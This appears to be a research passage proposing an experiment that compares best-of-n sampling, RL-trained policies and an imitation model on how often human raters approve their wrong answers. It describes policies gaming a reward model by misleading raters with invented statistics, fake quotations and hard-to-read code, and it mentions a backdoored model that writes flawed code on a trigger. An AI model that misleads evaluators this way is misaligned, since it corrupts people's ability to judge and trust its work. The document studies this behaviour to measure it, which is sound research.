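By contrast, Anthropic's RL policies seemed to do about as well as best-of-64 or better in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper reports tests of best-of-n with n of 1, 4, 16 and 64, using a 52-billion-parameter model and a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Human preference scores rose with n. The paper calls the comparison with RL very rough because the best-of-n tests came from an earlier stage of the research, with different data and settings. It also gives the KL divergence of best-of-64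 as log 64, about 4.2 nats, but the exact formula gives 3.17.

In their unpublished comparison, Stiennon and colleagues found the two methods about equal at the same proxy reward, so neither was consistently better across the three comparisons.

None of the three studies measured how often raters approved wrong answers. Nakano and colleagues came closest. Their human evaluators rated 75% of the best-of-64 system's answers as true on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But the researchers did not test whether people believed the false answers, and they did not evaluate an RL policy on that test. They did warn that citations make the answers look more authoritative and could lead users to rely on them too much.

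## How to run the comparison with human raters

No published study has matched best-of-n and RL answers on proxy reward, shown them to human raters, and counted how often the raters approved wrong answers. The design proposed below takes the raters' task from Wen and colleagues and the imitation methods from two papers on best-of-n. The choice of arms, the sample sizes and the interpretation of the outcomes do not come from these studies.

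### The arms

| Arm | Weights updated | What the method aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | No | Nothing further |
| Best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 | No | High proxy reward |
| Three RL checkpoints with the same average proxy rewards as those | Yes | High proxy reward |
| A model trained to imitate best-of-16 | Yes | The output distribution of best-of-16 |
| RL on true correctness | Yes | Correct answers |

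A saved checkpoint's proxy reward rarely matches that of best-of-16 exactly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* describes a softened version of best-of-n with a temperature that adjusts the amount of optimization more smoothly than changing n does, so tuning it can close a small remaining gap.

Training with RL on true correctness shows whether raters are misled because of a flaw in the reward. Wen and colleagues ran this control for question answering, but they didn't reward the argument, and the arguments were weak. A better control would add the reward model's score to the correctness reward whenever the chosen option is correct. The policy would then still learn to argue, but would get no reward for arguing well for a wrong option.

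Every policy and reward model has to see the whole passage, as in the corrected rerun by Chandna and colleagues. Correctness rose along with the proxy reward in that rerun, however, and a policy that mostly learns to answer correctly may mislead few raters, leaving little for the comparison to explain. The programming task is a sensible second setting because its weak check never depended on a passage. An experimenter could also keep a question-answering version whose reward model lacks the passage, and state that it models raters who cannot check the source.

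The comparison needs more than one RL run, because runs from the same starting policy can produce different final policies. Chandna and colleagues needed about eight A100 GPUs for three days per run with full passages, so three runs would take roughly 1,700 GPU hours.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

RL differs from best-of-n in that it updates the model's weights and aims at a different distribution of answers. A model trained by gradient descent to reproduce the output of best-of-16 helps separate the effects of these two differences, because its weights are updated, as in RL, but its target is the best-of-n distribution.

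In their BoNBoN method, Gui and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt from the starting policy, kept the best and the worst, and trained on a weighted sum of two losses. The supervised loss raises the probability of the best answer. The contrastive loss pushes the trained policy's gap between the best and worst answers' log-probabilities to exceed the starting policy's gap by a fixed amount.

That amount follows from the factor n·u^(n−1) that best-of-n applies to an answer at reward quantile u. The average of log u is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The gap should therefore grow by an average of

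(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is 18.15 nats for n = 8.

Neither loss works on its own. The supervised loss barely improved on the starting policy. The contrastive loss can fall even when both answers become less probable, as long as the worst answer's probability drops more, and in practice the lost probability moved to very long answers.

The contrastive loss also has a slightly different optimum from best-of-n, because it pulls every pair's gap toward the same number even though individual gaps are larger or smaller than the average. For n = 2, the exact minimum multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(2u), while best-of-2 uses a factor proportional to u. The win rates are 65.7% for the minimum and 66.7% for best-of-2, so the error is small at n = 2.

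In the dialogue experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 85% of comparisons with its starting policy. Best-of-8 should win 88.9%, and 85% corresponds to an n between five and six. Training took about three hours on three GPUs, so an experimenter can train several versions, aimed at n = 16, 24 and 32, and keep the one whose average proxy reward matches best-of-16. That version's answer lengths and spread of scores should also match those of best-of-16.

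*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) minimizes a mixture of the forward and backward KL divergences between the trained policy and best-of-n. The forward divergence averages over best-of-n's answers, so minimizing it amounts to supervised training on them. The backward divergence averages over the trained policy's answers, and its gradient is the same as that of KL-penalized RL with log u as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as the penalty coefficient. Best-of-n is therefore the exact solution of an RL problem in which an answer's rank replaces its score.

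Training on both losses lowered both divergences in a summarization task at n = 4, 8 and 16, whereas training on only one left the other divergence higher. Sessa and colleagues plot these results but give no final values, so it is hard to say how much mismatch remained. The mismatch probably grows with n, because the method estimates an answer's quantile u from a few samples. If it places a 90th-percentile answer at the 95th percentile, the target probability is too high by a factor of 2.25 at n = 16 and about 30 at n = 64.

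BoNBoN suits the matched comparison better than BOND, because half of BOND's training signal is a policy gradient, the kind of update whose effect is in question. If a BOND model misled raters as often as the RL policy, the experimenter could not tell whether weight updates in general or policy gradients in particular were responsible. The BoNBoN arm would also provide some evidence on a question Gui and colleagues leave open, which is whether methods that sample from the policy during training have a real advantage over BoNBoN.

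Repeated rounds of imitation, as in the iterative version of *BOND*, would also spoil the control arm by taking the policy well beyond any n chosen in advance. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a single round makes the policy only as good as best-of-n sampling from the starting policy, which developers see as a limit but a control needs.

The imitator and the RL policy should train on the same questions, and raters should judge their answers to different questions, so that both models have to generalize.

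### Which wrong answers to compare

The arms will get different questions wrong, and this can change the false positive rate without any change in persuasiveness. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and raters approve 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 70% of wrong answers to hard ones. A policy that gets every hard question and half the easy ones wrong has a false positive rate of 53%. If it then learns to answer all the easy questions, the rate rises to 70%, although its wrong answers are as convincing as before.

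Wen and colleagues counted only the questions that both of their policies got wrong, but doing the same with nine arms would leave very few questions. If half the questions are hard, and each arm independently misses 80% of the hard questions and 20% of the easy ones, two arms share errors on 34% of questions. All nine share errors on fewer than 7%, and nearly all of those are hard, so any result would hold only for the hardest questions.

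A better method is to sample from each arm until it gives a wrong answer to the question, up to a limit of perhaps 20 attempts. Raters then judge one wrong answer per arm for each question, and every question counts equally. This takes more computing time but no extra rater time. Some questions will drop out because an arm gives no wrong answer within the limit, and the experimenter should report how many.

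The comparison should report each arm's accuracy alongside its false positive rate, which covers only wrong answers. If one arm is wrong on half the questions and raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, they are misled on 30% of all questions. If another arm is wrong on 30% of the questions and raters approve 70% of its wrong answers, they are misled on 21%, so the second arm is safer to use despite its higher false positive rate. Raters should also judge correct answers from each arm, partly so that they cannot assume every answer is wrong. If approval rises equally for right and wrong answers, the arm has made raters more generous but no worse at telling the two apart.

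### Keeping the raters blind

Raters should not know which arm an answer came from, and nobody should judge the same question twice, since having seen the question before makes an answer easier to check. With nine arms and both a right and a wrong answer from each, every question needs 18 different raters. A rotating schedule can give each rater a similar number of answers from every arm.

Raters may be able to tell which method produced an answer even when the labels are hidden, because RL answers often have a recognizable length or layout. A rater who sees hundreds of them may learn to trust or distrust the style. Randomizing the order of the answers and giving raters no feedback during the study reduce this effect. The experimenter can also check for it by comparing each rater's early verdicts with the later ones.

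Wen and colleagues paid raters for programming verdicts on a scale that discouraged them from answering "unsure", and they warn that the confidence ratings are not true probabilities. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 and $2, respectively. A rater who believed a program had a 60% chance of being right would expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75%, so the scale rewarded overstating confidence. A yes-or-no verdict with a fixed bonus for being right would be enough to measure false positives.

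### How many answers the raters must judge

The usual formula for telling two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, gives the number of wrong answers needed in each arm:

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Power of 80% means that the experiment would detect a real gap of that size four times out of five.

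| False positive rates to tell apart | Wrong answers per arm |
|---|---|
| 41% and 65% | 67 |
| 50% and 65% | 170 |
| 57% and 65% | 583 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,471 |

The first row roughly matches the rise that Wen and colleagues measured with the task-specific reward model, and their study was large enough to detect it. The matched comparison is harder because best-of-n may account for most of that rise, leaving a smaller difference to detect.

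Failing to find a gap does not show that two arms are equal. To conclude that they are, the experimenter should choose a margin in advance, such as eight points, and require the whole 95% confidence interval of the gap to fall inside it. If both true rates are 65%, this takes about 750 wrong answers per arm.

With 750 wrong and 750 right answers in each of nine arms, raters would give 13,500 verdicts. At three minutes each, that is 675 hours, compared with about 150 for the whole study by Wen and colleagues. At their rate of $3 for a correct question-answering verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, the verdicts would cost between $20,000 and $40,000. To save money, an experimenter could drop the arms at n = 4 and n = 64 and test RL, best-of-n and the imitator at n = 16 only.

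These figures treat every verdict as independent, but some raters approve more than others. If each of 35 raters judged only one arm, about four people would judge each arm. A correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same rater would then mean that 750 wrong answers give only as much information as about 73 independent ones. When every rater judges every arm, a rater's leniency cancels out of the comparison.

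Some raters will still be more vulnerable than others to the RL policy in particular. If the gap between two arms varies across raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, using 35 raters adds 1.7 points of uncertainty that collecting more answers cannot remove. The power to detect a difference between 57% and 65% with 750 wrong answers then drops to about 75%. Spreading the same number of verdicts over 70 raters brings it back to about 82%. With ten raters, the number in the original programming study, the experiment could not reliably detect a gap below about nine points, however many programs they judged.

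### Reading the outcomes

If RL and best-of-n mislead raters equally, that supports the view that optimization pressure is enough to mislead them, at least up to n = 64. The result could also mean that the RL policy misleads raters more only later in training, at proxy rewards that no practical n can reach, or that raters approve nearly every wrong answer from both methods, which would hide any difference between them.

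**RL misleads more.** The weight updates then seem to add something, and the imitator helps identify what. If the imitator misleads about as much as best-of-16, updating weights is harmless in itself, and the difference comes from RL's own target or its repeated sampling from a changing policy. If it misleads about as much as the RL policy, almost any training toward high scores may be enough to cause the increase, perhaps because training makes a network's arguments more uniform and coherent. An intermediate result is harder to interpret, since the imitator's imperfect copy of best-of-16 could account for part of the gap.

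Matching on proxy reward has two possible problems that need to be ruled out first. The RL policy's scores may be more spread out than the best-of-n policy's at the same average, and the reward model may score the RL policy's unfamiliar style too low. To check for these problems, the experimenter can compare false positive rates among answers with similar scores, and redraw the curves against win rate and KL divergence.

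If best-of-n misleads raters more than the RL policy does, that would fit the idea that selection finds a different weakness in the reward model on each question, while RL learns general habits that raters can recognize. It would also be evidence against the worry that RL makes a policy especially good at deception. But the same result would appear if the reward model overrated the RL answers. Raters may also have grown tired of the RL policy's habits over several hundred verdicts, more exposure than an ordinary user would get. If the gap is missing from each rater's first few dozen verdicts, fatigue is the likelier cause.

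If neither the RL-trained policy nor best-of-n sampling misleads raters more than the starting policy does, there is no effect to explain, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two accounts. This is a real possibility when raters can see the full passage. It would suggest that the original result depended heavily on the missing text, though weak optimization or unusually careful raters could also produce it. The programming task and the openly handicapped reward model are included to guard against this outcome.

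The arm trained on true correctness is a check on all four. If its false positive rate rises as much as the others', a flawed reward cannot be the main cause.

### Equal rates from different tricks

The best-of-n and RL arms can both fool raters 65% of the time for unrelated reasons. Best-of-n might select invented statistics that the starting policy already writes now and then, while the RL policy writes programs that nobody can read. A tool that checks quotations would help raters with the invented statistics but not with the unreadable programs.

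The experimenter therefore has to count tricks as well as approvals. Wen and colleagues describe the tricks mostly through examples, but they did count two features of wrong programs. The RL policy's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow than the starting policy's. A script can count these features and check whether each quotation appears in the passage. Human coders who do not know which arm produced each output need to identify contradictions and false causal claims.

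A general-purpose lie detector is not a substitute for this comparison. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the RL policy's wrong programs, and it did little better than guessing. In earlier work, a probe had spotted flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it when triggered.

The rate of each trick in the starting policy's own answers limits how often best-of-n can return it. The best-of-64 arm already draws 64 answers per question, which gives 48,000 answers over 750 questions. Suppose 0.5% of them include an invented study, spread evenly over the questions. Best-of-64 can then return one at most 27% of the time. If the RL policy includes one in 60% of its answers, best-of-n would need at least 183 draws per question to match it. RL has then made the trick more common than best-of-64 could, even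 if raters approve both arms' wrong answers equally often. If the trick never appears in the 48,000 answers, its average rate is probably below 0.006%, and best-of-64 could return it at most 0.4% of the time.

A trick can appear often without raising approval, so the experimenter can test its effect by removing it. For example, they can delete the invented quotations from some wrong answers and give the edited versions to raters who have not seen the question. If approval falls as much for the RL policy's answers as for best-of-n's, the two methods probably rely on that trick to a similar degree.
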